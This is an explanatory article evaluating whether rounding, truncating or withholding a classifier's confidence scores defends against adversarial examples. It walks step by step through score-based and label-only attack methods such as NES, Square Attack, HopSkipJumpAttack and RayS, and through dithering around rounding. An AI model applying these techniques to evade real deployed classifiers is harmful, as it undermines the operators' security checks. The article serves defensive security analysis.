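# Does reducing the precision of a model's outputs stop adversarial attacks?

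## What is being reduced, and what is it supposed to prevent?

Output reduction is a security measure for services that run a machine-learning model on inputs from outsiders. Such a service often returns a label with confidence scores, which show how strongly the model favours each possible label. The operator can round the scores, withhold some of them, add random noise, or return only the label. Security organisations recommend this against several kinds of attack, including adversarial attacks, in which somebody changes an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. An attacker without access to the model's internals often finds the right change by trial and error, and detailed scores make each trial more informative. Coarser scores should therefore make the search harder, but the model is unchanged, so the same inputs still fool it.

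Reducing output precision changes only the numbers that a service sends out. It is unrelated to quantisation, in which engineers store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Most experiments use image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, partly because pixel values vary continuously and so suit the mathematics of the attacks.

### One image through a classifier

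Take a colour photograph of a cat, 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier's input is a list of 150,528 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the classifier has three classes: cat, fox and dog. Its last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit, say 3.2 for cat, 2.5 for fox and 0.4 for dog. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

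*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The three exponentials are 24.53, 12.18 and 1.49, and they add up to 38.21. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.6421 for cat, 0.3189 for fox and 0.0390 for dog. These are the confidence scores, and the label is cat, the class with the highest score.

A service that returns precise probabilities instead of logits hides very little, because the differences between the logits can be calculated from the probabilities. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.6421 / 0.3189 is 0.70, which is the difference between the logits 3.2 and 2.5. The only information lost is a constant added to all the logits, which doesn't affect the label.

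The most useful single number for an attacker is the margin, the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. Here it is 0.6421 − 0.3189 = 0.3232. Once the margin falls below zero, the label is no longer "cat" and the attack has succeeded. The inputs at which the label changes form the decision boundary. One can picture it as a surface through the space of all possible images, with the cat photograph some distance to one side.

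An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make the model get it wrong. Without a limit the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a fox. Researchers commonly cap the change to any single pixel value, for instance at 8/255 of the full range, or about 0.031. Other limits cap the number of altered pixels or the overall size of the change. All of these limits are proxies for the requirement that a person would still see a cat. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the problem back to spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to use the gradient to produce adversarial examples for neural networks.

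The gradient of the margin is a list of slopes, one for each of the 150,528 input numbers, giving the rate at which the margin changes as that number increases. Suppose the average size of these slopes is only 0.0001. An attacker who knows the sign of every slope can move every input number by 0.031 in the direction that lowers the margin. If the slopes stay roughly constant, the margin falls by 0.0001 × 0.031 × 150,528, or about 0.47. That is more than enough to wipe out a margin of 0.32, although no single pixel has changed by much. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, so the attacker needs information about the direction.

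### The same answer in five forms

The table shows what a service might return for three versions of the photograph. In the second, an attacker has made a small trial change, which moves the logits to 3.19, 2.52 and 0.40. The third is a finished adversarial example with logits of 2.8, 2.9 and 0.4.

| What the service returns | Original photograph | After a small trial change | Adversarial example |
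|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | cat 0.6421, fox 0.3189, dog 0.0390 | cat 0.6357, fox 0.3253, dog 0.0390 | fox 0.5033, cat 0.4554, dog 0.0413 |
| Highest score only (top-1) | cat 0.6421 | cat 0.6357 | fox 0.5033 |
| Scores rounded to one decimal | cat 0.6, fox 0.3, dog 0.0 | cat 0.6, fox 0.3, dog 0.0 | fox 0.5, cat 0.5, dog 0.0 |
| Label only | cat | cat | fox |
| Scores with random noise (one draw) | cat 0.6221, fox 0.3289, dog 0.0490 | cat 0.6657, fox 0.2953, dog 0.0390 | fox 0.5233, cat 0.4354, dog 0.0413 |

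The trial change helped the attacker by reducing the true margin from 0.3232 to 0.3104. An attacker can detect this progress from the full scores or from the top-1 score alone. (Services with many classes often return the five or ten highest scores, a practice known as top-k.) Rounding to one decimal hides the progress completely, but rounding to two would still show the fox score rising from 0.32 to 0.33. With noisy scores, the margin appears to grow from 0.2932 to 0.3704, because the noise is larger than the effect of the change. An attacker who sees only the label can't detect any progress.

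The forms are nearly the same in the last column. The label has changed from cat to fox, and a service that returns labels will return "fox" whatever the operator does to the scores.

### Attackers with the weights and attackers with queries

How much reducing precision matters depends on what the attacker has access to. In a white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately and calculate the gradient directly, as often as necessary, so the scores that the public service returns are irrelevant. This applies to any model whose weights the developer has published, or that an attacker has stolen or copied off a device.

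In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most query it, sending one input and receiving one answer each time. Vassilev and colleagues divide these attacks by the kind of answer. Score-based attacks use confidence scores or logits to decide how to change the input next. Label-only attacks, which they call decision-based, use only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues describe the label-only setting as more restrictive, but they list several methods that work in it and report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Removing the scores therefore moves an attacker from score-based attacks to label-only ones.

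The attacker can also avoid most of the querying with a transfer attack. They build or download a proxy model, calculate gradients on it, and then use the finished adversarial example on the real target.

Some attackers evade classifiers without doing any calculation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than an optimisation method, so rounding the scores would have made little difference to them.

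### What the guidance recommends

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and measures against them. In version 2026.07, MITRE revised the entry on output reduction, AML.M0002, which is now called "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation". The measure aims to "reduce the fidelity and amount of information returned by predictive AI inference endpoints". MITRE expects this to make it harder to discover what a model is, to extract or replicate it, and to optimise adversarial examples without access to its internals. It advises operators to return only what the application requires. Depending on the use, that may mean withholding confidence scores, logits, class rankings or other details, or giving them with less precision.

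The catalogue links each measure to the attack techniques it is meant to counter. AML.M0002 has eleven such links, and two of them, read together, go beyond the search for adversarial examples or the copying of models. One concerns crafting adversarial inputs, and the other concerns verification, an attacker's check that a crafted input fools the target. PromptRiskDB's *Verify Attack*, a third party's copy of ATLAS material from May 2026, lists the measure under its older name, "Passive AI Output Obfuscation", and states that it reduces an adversary's ability to verify an attack. The revised description of July does not mention verification, but the data file still contains the link with the same wording.

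MITRE offers little support for either link. The entry explains each in a single sentence and lists no references. For model extraction and some related techniques, it suggests showing fewer results, using less specific classes, reducing numerical precision, and applying randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing fits awkwardly in this list because it changes the classifier's decisions, while rounding a score does not. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as building a new classifier that returns the original's most likely prediction under random noise, which can guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter the label.

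In the catalogue's entry on limiting the number of queries, MITRE warns that the measure may not protect against attacks that need few requests or that run against an offline model. Its description of output obfuscation has no such warning, though the same two exceptions plainly apply.

*Input threats*, part of the AI security guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), discusses the weaknesses more openly. Its "Obscure confidence" control covers rounding, coarse ranges and the removal of confidence information. Where users need the scores, as in medical decision support, OWASP still advises giving only as much detail as they need, with rounding or added noise. The stated goal is to make attacks "harder, slower, and less reliable". OWASP recommends the control alongside others, such as rate limits, which it judges by how much they delay an attacker.

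The limitations follow in the same text:

- Attackers may still estimate the confidence by sending small variations of an input and observing whether the output changes.
- The control does not fully prevent attacks that use labels alone. OWASP's example is membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Noise and missing detail can make the service less useful or less accurate.
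- Against attackers who lack access to the model's internals, the control can resemble gradient masking, which hides the slopes an attacker would follow without removing the adversarial examples, and which OWASP calls fragile if used alone.

OWASP adds that operators should test how much the control reduces the risk in their own system rather than assume that it does. Elsewhere on the page, it makes an exception for attackers who can work on the same or a similar model.

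NIST's taxonomy does not recommend reducing output precision as a defence against adversarial examples. In it, Vassilev and colleagues report that stronger attacks have defeated many of the proposed defences, including several that relied on masking gradients. They name three classes of defence that have held up: adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples with the correct labels; randomized smoothing; and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model's output has a given property. All three concern the model's decisions, and each reduces accuracy or requires more computation.

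The list covers ways to make models resistant, not ways to make attacks take more effort, so the omission of rounding does not show that it is useless. Vassilev and colleagues also say little about defences aimed at the querying itself. They caution that well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries, but they are discussing model extraction, so the caution is weak evidence of NIST's view on adversarial examples. In a later draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposed a general control on output filtering for possible inclusion, but did not mention the precision of scores.

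### Three claims in one

The advice contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

MITRE and OWASP say only that reducing output precision makes adversarial attacks harder, not that it makes them impossible. Researchers usually measure difficulty by the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack succeeds within its limits, and by the query budget, which is the largest number of queries the attacker may make for each input. Suppose that an attack succeeds on 95% of images with a budget of 500 queries, and that after rounding it needs 5,000 to do the same. That attack has become harder, but an attacker who can switch to a label-only method that needs about 500 queries is little worse off. Rounding stops attacks only if the success rate stays low at any query budget, even when the attacker knows about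 the rounding.

Another question is whether reducing the output can keep attackers from verifying that an attack worked. The example of the cat that became a fox suggests that it cannot, at least where the service returns the model's actual label. This is less clear where the service adds noise to its answers or acts on the label without showing it to users.

Reducing output precision makes an attack harder only if the attacker learns from the target's answers. According to OWASP, a transfer attack needs no queries to the target, because the attacker can craft the adversarial input on a similar model. If that model is a good enough proxy, the precision of the target's scores affects the attack only when the attacker needs those scores to train the proxy or check the result.

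## How do attackers infer gradients from scores, and what does rounding change?

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can't calculate the gradient, but can estimate it from precise scores by changing the input slightly, querying the service again and comparing the two scores. In gradient estimation, the attacker combines many such comparisons to estimate the gradient, then changes the whole image at once. In random search, the attacker doesn't estimate the gradient and keeps any change that lowers the margin.

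### Estimating the gradient

The simplest method takes one input number at a time. The attacker raises it by a small amount *h* and queries the service, lowers it by the same amount and queries again, then divides the difference between the two scores by 2*h*. The result approximates the slope for that number. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) explains that ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), a 2017 attack, works this way. A full gradient takes two queries for every input number, or 536,406 queries for a colour image 299 pixels square (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*). The attacker also needs a new gradient after every step, so ZOO measures only some of the slopes each time.

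Later attacks change all the input numbers at once. The attacker draws a random direction *u*, which is a list of random numbers as long as the input, and moves the image a short distance μ along it. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give a widely used formula, in which *f* is the margin, *x* is the image and the attacker averages over *m* directions:

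gradient ≈ (1/*m*) Σᵢ { [*f*(*x* + μ*u*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*)] / μ } × *u*ᵢ

The part in curly brackets is the slope along one direction. Suppose μ is 0.001, the first direction raises the margin by 0.0004, and the second lowers it by 0.0002. The slopes are 0.4 and −0.2, and the estimate from these two directions is (0.4*u*₁ − 0.2*u*₂)/2. Each direction is weighted by its slope, so directions in which the margin barely changes contribute almost nothing. The estimate for any one pixel is poor, but slightly more of the signs are right than wrong, which is enough to lower the margin when there are 150,000 input numbers.

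Ilyas and colleagues used a version called NES (natural evolution strategies). They made each estimate from 50 probes in opposite pairs, *x* + μ*u* and *x* − μ*u*, with μ at 0.001. They then moved every input number by a fixed step according to the sign of its estimated slope, pulled any number that had passed the limit back to it, and repeated the process. They estimate that this needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier attacks that estimated gradients. Bandit attacks need even fewer queries because they use two regularities that Javeri and colleagues describe. The gradient changes little from one step to the next, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes.

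### Keeping whatever lowers the margin

Random search needs less information from each answer because the attacker only needs to know whether the margin fell, not by how much. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the usual loop. The attacker generates a changed image within the limit, calculates its margin from the returned scores, and keeps the image only if the margin is lower than before. The loop ends when the margin falls below zero or the query budget runs out.

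The attacks in this family differ in the changes they try. SimBA alters a single pixel value or frequency component of the image, while Square Attack recolours a randomly placed square. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) counts both among the most powerful attacks on services that return confidence scores. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), Square Attack has a high success rate with only a few dozen queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

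An attack that succeeds in a few dozen queries must be taking large steps. If 50 queries eliminate a margin of 0.32, the margin falls by an average of 0.0064 per query. Because the attacker discards many of the trials, the successful ones must reduce it by more than that. A gradient probe of 0.001, by contrast, may change the score only in the fourth decimal place. Rounding is therefore more likely to hide the effect of a gradient probe than that of a large step.

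### The arithmetic of rounding

If the score rises with a slope of 0.4 in some direction, moving the input by 0.001 in that direction raises the score by 0.0004. Rounding to two decimals groups scores into bands 0.01 wide, so the rounded score changes only if the original score was within 0.0004 of the top of its band. If the score's position within its band is random, this happens with probability 0.0004 / 0.01, or 4%. In the other 96% of cases, the attacker sees two identical scores and concludes that the slope is zero. In the 4%, the rounded scores differ by 0.01, which suggests a slope of 10, or 25 times the true value.

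The attacker can solve this by using a longer probe. A probe of 0.05 moves the score by 0.02, which is two whole bands, so the attacker recovers the correct slope of 0.4. The table shows the chance that two rounded scores differ for the same slope and four probe lengths.

| Probe | True change in score | Three decimals | Two decimals | One decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
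| 0.005 | 0.002 | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Longer probes increase the error from curvature. Suppose the slope falls by 10 per unit of distance along this direction. Over a probe of 0.05, the score gains 0.02 from the initial slope of 0.4 but loses ½ × 10 × 0.05², or 0.0125, to curvature. Even with unrounded scores, the attacker would then estimate a slope of 0.15 instead of 0.4. With a probe of 0.001, the estimate would be 0.395.

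Opposite pairs of probes cancel this particular error. The score changes by +0.0075 at one end and −0.0325 at the other, and the difference of 0.04 over a distance of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.4 again. Errors from less regular bends don't cancel. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, warn that large probes make the gradient estimate less accurate, which limits what an attacker can do about noisy scores. The same limit applies to rounded scores.

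The attacker can also keep the short probe and vary the starting point. In the 0.001 example, the measured slope is 0 in 96% of cases and 10 in the other 4%, which averages to the true value of 0.4. To get this average, the attacker adds small random changes to the image, enough to shift the score by about the width of a band, and measures the same direction from each new starting point. Repeating the same query wouldn't help, because the service rounds the same score the same way every time. On average, the two rounded scores first differ after 25 pairs of queries, which reveals the sign of the slope. After 1,000 pairs, the attacker should have seen about 40 differences, which gives an estimate of 0.4, give or take 0.06. Audio engineers call this technique dither. It relies on the slope staying roughly constant over the range of the random changes.

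Rounding scores to two decimals multiplies the number of queries needed to find one slope's sign by about 25 if the attacker uses very short probes, and by much less if longer probes work.

The effect of rounding on random search depends largely on how the attacker handles ties, where a change leaves the margin the same. Fu and colleagues' loop keeps a change only if it lowers the margin, whereas Dashtbani and colleagues describe a version that also keeps ties. The two rules hardly differ with precise scores, but rounding turns most small changes into ties. An attacker who rejects ties makes no progress until a single change moves the margin across a rounding boundary. An attacker who accepts them accumulates changes whose effects are hidden by rounding, some raising the true margin and others lowering it. This attacker still rejects any change that visibly raises the margin, and so keeps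 each visible drop.

A simple model shows how much this slows an attack. Suppose the service rounds the margin to bands of 0.01, and each random change is equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.0004. An attacker with precise scores gets from the top of a band to the bottom in about 50 tries, because 25 helpful changes are enough and half of all changes help. An attacker who sees rounded scores and accepts ties moves back and forth within the band and needs about 650 tries. If each change moves the margin by 0.005 instead, the two attackers need 4 and 6 tries. Real changes vary in size, and more of them raise the margin as the attack progresses, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, rounding to two decimals probably does little to slow an attack that takes steps as large as Square Attack's.

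### A score stuck at 1.00

Rounding interferes more with gradient estimation when scores are near 0 or 1. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.99997 and the service returns 1.00. The returned score won't change until the true score falls below 0.995. With only two classes, the cat's lead in logits would have to shrink from 10.4 to 5.3, about half of the way to the decision boundary. Jitter doesn't help, because every image near the original also gets 1.00, so the attacker can't estimate a gradient until the input has moved a long way.

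The same photograph is not very difficult to attack when the service returns full-precision scores. If the runner-up's score rises from 0.00003 to 0.00004, it has grown by a third, and an attacker can see that change clearly in the logarithm of the score. Khan and colleagues report that the logarithm is crucial to attacks of ZOO's type because well-trained models produce such lopsided outputs. If the service rounds the runner-up's score to 0.00, the attacker can't take its logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

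Aithal and Li measured how much a short probe changes such scores. On an ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, a probe of 0.00001 changed the score by 0.00000005 on average. On a smaller model for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, a probe of 0.001 changed the score by 0.0002 on average, and the median change was far smaller. So for many photographs, rounding scores to even four decimals would hide the effect of a short probe.

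The attacker can escape the plateau by making large blind changes to the input, by applying a change computed on a proxy model, or by starting from a different input. Ilyas and colleagues used a different starting input to deal with another kind of missing information.

### Services that return only the top scores

Returning only the top-k scores does little to hinder an attacker who will accept any wrong label. If the model returns two or more scores, the attacker can still calculate the margin between the top two. If it returns only one, they can push that score down until the label changes.

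Truncation matters more in a targeted attack, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label. To make a classifier label a photograph of skiers as "dog", the attacker needs to raise the score for "dog", which is unlikely to be on the list. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started with a photograph of a dog, which had "dog" at the top of the list, and gradually changed it to resemble the skiing photograph. At each stage they tightened the limit on how far any pixel value could differ from the skiing photograph, then used NES to raise the score for "dog" again. If "dog" dropped off the list, they went back and tightened the limit by less. The attack ended when the image was within the permitted distance of the skiing photograph and the classifier still returned "dog".

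They also devised an attack for services that return no scores at all. It takes an image that currently has the target label, makes 50 copies with tiny random changes, and counts how many keep the label. The attacker feeds that share to the same gradient estimator in place of the missing score. The method resembles jitter applied to the coarsest possible rounding. Each probe now requires 50 queries instead of one.

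Ilyas and colleagues ran all three attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that labels 78% of ordinary test images correctly. They picked 1,000 test images at random, or 100 for the label-only attack, and gave each a random target class. No pixel value could change by more than 0.05. In the truncated setting, the attacker saw only the top label and its score, the hardest case of that setting.

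| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

Truncation multiplied the median number of queries by 4.3, and removing the scores altogether multiplied it by about 234. Success rates fell much less, so withholding scores greatly delayed patient attackers but stopped very few of them. These figures are from 2018 and cover the first methods of their kind, tested on one model. Modern label-only attacks need far fewer queries. The experiment also used targeted attacks, which are harder than attacks that succeed with any wrong label.

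Ilyas and colleagues also tried the truncated attack on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. The service returned scores for a varying number of labels, up to ten, and those scores were not probabilities. They still got it to label a photograph of skiers "dog" without changing any pixel value by more than 0.1. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) reports that the attack took about 20,000 queries. This single image shows that the attack could work on a live service with uninterpretable scores, but not how often it would have worked.

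Researchers have paid this setting little attention since then. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found that only the 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues was designed for top-k scores. Yet they consider this the most likely form of access to a deployed classifier. They adapted Square Attack to use only the top score and allowed up to 100,000 queries for each targeted attack. Their version clearly outperformed the 2018 attack as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label, mostly outperformed both.

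Nobody has probably yet built a good attack for this setting, since seeing a score should not handicap the attacker. Measured success rates with truncated scores therefore probably understate the danger. The comparison also points to a limit on what any reduction of the scores can achieve. As long as the service returns the true label, neither rounding nor truncation can make an attack harder than it is with the best label-only method.

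### Experiments that coarsened the scores

Few studies have tested rounding directly. The closest test on image classifiers is by Aithal and Li, who reduced output precision from 32 bits to 8, 4 and 2 bits and ran targeted attacks with ZOO and a more efficient successor, AutoZOOM. Coarser outputs didn't lower the success rate in any test. On CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on 97% of images at full precision and on 100% at each of the three lower settings, while AutoZOOM stayed at 99.89% throughout. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ZOO succeeded on 100% of images and AutoZOOM on 94.5% at every precision. Aithal and Li also argue mathematically that quantisation to two or more bits disturbs the attacker's estimate too little to matter.

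That result is hard to reconcile with how rounding works. Two bits allow only four values. If those values were evenly spaced between 0 and 1, they would be 0.33 apart, and a probe that moves the score by 0.0002 would almost never change the rounded score. AutoZOOM depends on short probes, so it should then have succeeded much less often, yet its success rates are identical to the last digit. Perhaps the quantised outputs still preserved small differences because the allowed values were closer together at lower scores. An operator therefore can't learn much from the experiment about rounding probabilities to one or two decimals. The experiment also compares success rates rather than query counts, so it can't show whether coarser scores slowed the attacks down.

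An older and clearer test comes from face recognition. The software returns a score for how closely a new image matches a stored record of someone's face. By 2001, attackers had learned to rebuild a likeness of that person by making random changes to an image and keeping those that raised the score. That year the BioAPI Consortium, an industry group, recommended returning scores only in coarse steps, so that small changes to the image would not visibly affect the score. MITRE and OWASP now give much the same advice.

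Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, got around this by deliberately moving the score to the edge of a step, rather than relying on random jitter. The attack works on one quarter of the image at a time. Before testing any change there, Adler added random noise to the opposite quarter, using a bisection search to find the smallest amount that made the rounded score drop by one step. The true score was then just below the edge, so a slight improvement would return the rounded score to its previous value. Adler then tried 15 strengths of a typical facial pattern, kept the best and removed the noise before moving on.

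Adler ran the attack against a commercial product using five target faces and three step sizes, the finest equivalent to no rounding. Each run took 135,000 comparisons, or about two hours on a desktop computer of the time. For a representative face, the confidence that the rebuilt image and the record showed the same person rose from 0.229 to 0.998 with the finest steps, 0.997 with the middle size and 0.978 with the coarsest. Coarser steps also slowed the attack. At the coarsest setting, where one step could change the confidence by as much as 10.6 percentage points, the rebuilt image would not have fooled a system set to accept only 1% of impostors. Adler expected a longer or better-tuned attack to do better, and pointed out that steps this coarse also remove much of the score's information for legitimate users.

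Adler measured how an attack designed around the rounding performs as the steps get coarser, which Aithal and Li did not. The attack slowed down and ended with a somewhat worse result, but still made most of the progress that precise scores allowed. However, five faces are a small sample, and rebuilding a face is a different task from slightly altering a photograph so that a model misclassifies it. Research on biometric systems has since moved on to attackers who see no score. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) describes an attack that uses only whether each login attempt succeeded.

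## Can adversarial examples be found when only the label is returned?

A bare label is the coarsest useful output a classification service can return, since it shows only which side of the decision boundary an input is on. An attacker learns nothing from the label of a photograph well inside the "cat" region, because every small change still returns "cat". The label is informative at the boundary, where a tiny change returns "cat" or "fox" depending on its direction. Label-only attacks therefore find the boundary first and then search along it.

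On ordinary image classifiers, the best label-only attacks succeed on nearly every image, usually within a few hundred queries if any wrong label will do. A score-based attack changes the original photograph until its label changes, whereas a label-only attack starts with an image that already gets a wrong label but looks too different from the original, and shrinks the difference until it is within the limit.

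### Following the boundary

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced an attack that later work often uses as a standard of comparison. For the cat photograph, it goes as follows:

1. The attacker finds any image that gets a wrong label, for instance by mixing more and more random noise into the photograph until the service stops answering "cat". In a targeted attack, they start with a photograph of the target class.
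2. They look for the boundary by bisection, querying the image halfway between the original and the noisy one. If the label is still wrong, this image replaces the noisy one. If the service returns "cat", the boundary is in the other half. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries locate the boundary to one part in 1,024.
3. Starting just on the wrong side of the boundary, they send *B* probes, each a tiny distance δ away in a random direction.
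4. They average the directions, with a weight of +1 for those that returned a wrong label and −1 for those that returned "cat".
5. They take a step in the resulting direction, which leads away from the "cat" region. If the new image gets the label "cat" after all, they halve the step and try again.
6. They bisect towards the original once more, which should bring them to a boundary point closer to it than the last one. Then they return to step 3.

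The average in step 4 is an estimate of the direction in which the margin falls fastest:

direction ≈ (1/*B*) Σᵢ φ(*x* + δ*u*ᵢ) × *u*ᵢ

Here *x* is the boundary point, *u*ᵢ is a random direction of length 1, and φ is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for "cat". The formula is almost the same as the one for precise scores, but it uses the sign of each slope instead of its size. Chen and colleagues prove that, at the boundary, the average of these estimates approaches the true direction as δ shrinks.

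In practice the attacker is never exactly on the boundary, so one label comes up more often. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average φ from each φ and dividing by *B* − 1 instead of *B*. Suppose 80 of 100 probes return a wrong label and 20 return "cat". The average φ is 0.6, so the weights become 0.4 and −1.6, and each "cat" counts four times as much as each wrong label.

Ten bisection queries are not enough for this estimate. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, so a probe of length δ typically moves only δ/388 towards or away from it, where 388 is the square root of 150,528. If the starting point is much further from the boundary than that, nearly all the probes return the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore bisect more precisely for larger images. For an image of this size, the version that minimises the overall change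 locates the boundary to about one part in 58 million, which takes only 26 queries.

Each of these probes changes a typical input number by less than a millionth when the current image differs from the original by 0.1 in a typical number. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so saving the probe as a file would erase such a change. An attacker who has to upload image files needs larger probes, which make the estimates less accurate, so laboratory results may somewhat overstate how well the attack works.

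The first round uses 100 probes, and the number grows in proportion to the square root of the round number. Five rounds take about 840 probes and 130 bisection queries, so a limit of 1,000 queries is enough for about five rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-50 classifier using 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives their median distances as the typical (root-mean-square) change to an input number, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also includes two older attacks, described below.

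| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 0.095 | 0.082 | 0.007 |
| Optimisation attack, any wrong label | 0.087 | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 0.186 | 0.100 | 0.028 |

HopSkipJump made slightly smaller changes to images with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. On the small CIFAR-10 images, its targeted version needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to make changes as small as those made by well-known white-box attacks.

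### What a one-bit answer costs

A calculation shows how much accuracy an attacker loses by seeing only the sign of each slope. Assume the margin changes linearly around a boundary point, and let *g* be the margin's gradient, scaled to length 1. The attacker draws *B* random directions in *d* dimensions, where *B* is much smaller than *d*. To keep the algebra short, suppose every entry of each direction *u* has a standard normal distribution. The slope along *u* is then *s* = *g* · *u*, which also has a standard normal distribution.

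An attacker with exact scores weights each direction by its slope. The part of the average that points along *g* is the mean of *s*², which is 1. Each direction also has a random part at right angles to *g*. These parts mostly cancel out, leaving a remainder of length about √(*d*/*B*). The quality of the estimate is the cosine of its angle with the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle:

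cosine with exact differences ≈ 1 / √(1 + *d*/*B*) ≈ √(*B*/*d*)

An attacker with labels weights each direction by +1 or −1. The part along *g* is now the mean of |*s*|, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The remainder has the same length as before, so:

cosine with signs ≈ √(2*B*/(π*d*))

The estimate from signs is about 80% as good. The cosine grows with the square root of the number of probes, *B*, so the attacker can make up the loss by using about 1.57 (π/2) times as many probes.

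With 1,000 probes of the cat photograph, the estimated gradient has a cosine with the true gradient of about 0.082 using exact differences and 0.065 using only their signs. A random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.0026, so the estimate from signs is about 25 times better than a guess. If all the slopes were the same size, the attacker would get the direction right for 52.6% of the input numbers using labels and 53.3% using exact scores. Most of the error comes from having far fewer probes than dimensions, and precise scores don't reduce that error.

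The factor of 1.57 holds only at the boundary. Suppose the attacker stops the bisection early and starts at twice the distance that a typical probe moves towards or away from the boundary. Under the same model, the attacker then needs about 5 times as many probes as at the boundary, or about 55 times as many without subtracting the average answer. The calculation also leaves out the bisection and any curvature of the boundary. Its most important omission is that an attacker with only labels has to work inwards from a distant image, while one with scores can measure slopes at the original photograph.

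### Other ways to use a label

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2017, is a random walk. At each step, the attacker tries a random change that brings the mislabelled image a little closer to the original, and keeps it only if the label is still wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that discarding the other changes wastes queries, because a change that restores the correct label also carries information about the boundary. HopSkipJump uses these results as its −1 terms.

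*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) showed how to use labels to measure a continuous number, the distance from the original photograph in a given direction at which the label changes. The attacker measures this distance by moving outwards in steps until the label changes and then bisecting the last step. They then look for the direction in which the distance is shortest. To do this, they estimate the distance's gradient from small changes of direction, just as they would with a confidence score, averaging 20 comparisons each time. Withholding the scores therefore doesn't stop an attacker from measuring progress, but each measurement takes several queries.

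The early version needed many queries. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Cheng and colleagues used 127,086 queries to bring the average overall distance down to 4.71. The Boundary Attack reached 5.98 with about the same number. HopSkipJump later reached a median distance of 0.84 with 20,000 queries, though on different photographs. Cheng and colleagues also fooled gradient-boosted decision trees within 30,000 queries. These models make decisions in discrete steps and have no gradient, so the attack doesn't depend on a smooth score inside the model.

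RayS, from 2020, uses the same distance but doesn't estimate a gradient. It considers only directions in which every pixel value changes by the same amount, either up or down. The attacker starts with every value moving up, then tries reversing the direction for one half of the image, then the other half, then quarters and smaller blocks, keeping each reversal that brings the boundary closer. These directions suit attacks that limit how much any pixel value can change, because the most effective changes tend to push every value to that limit.

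*ADBA*, a 2025 paper by Wang, Zuo and colleagues, says that RayS uses about ten bisection queries to measure each distance to an accuracy of about 0.001. Their own attack avoids most of these queries because the attacker needs to know only which of two directions is better. The attacker tries both at the same strength, and if only one changes the label, that one is better and the comparison ends. The best strength to try is one at which a random direction has an even chance of changing the label. The two results then differ half the time, so a comparison takes an average of two attempts, or four queries. In practice, the average was between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

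Wang and colleagues tested both attacks on six ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 photographs for each. The attacks could change any pixel value by at most 0.05 and make up to 10,000 queries. RayS succeeded on at least 98.8% of the photographs, with medians between 295 and 721 queries. The better version of the new attack succeeded on at least 99.5%, with medians between 115 and 273. When limited to 1,000 queries, RayS succeeded on about 80% and the new attack on about 90%.

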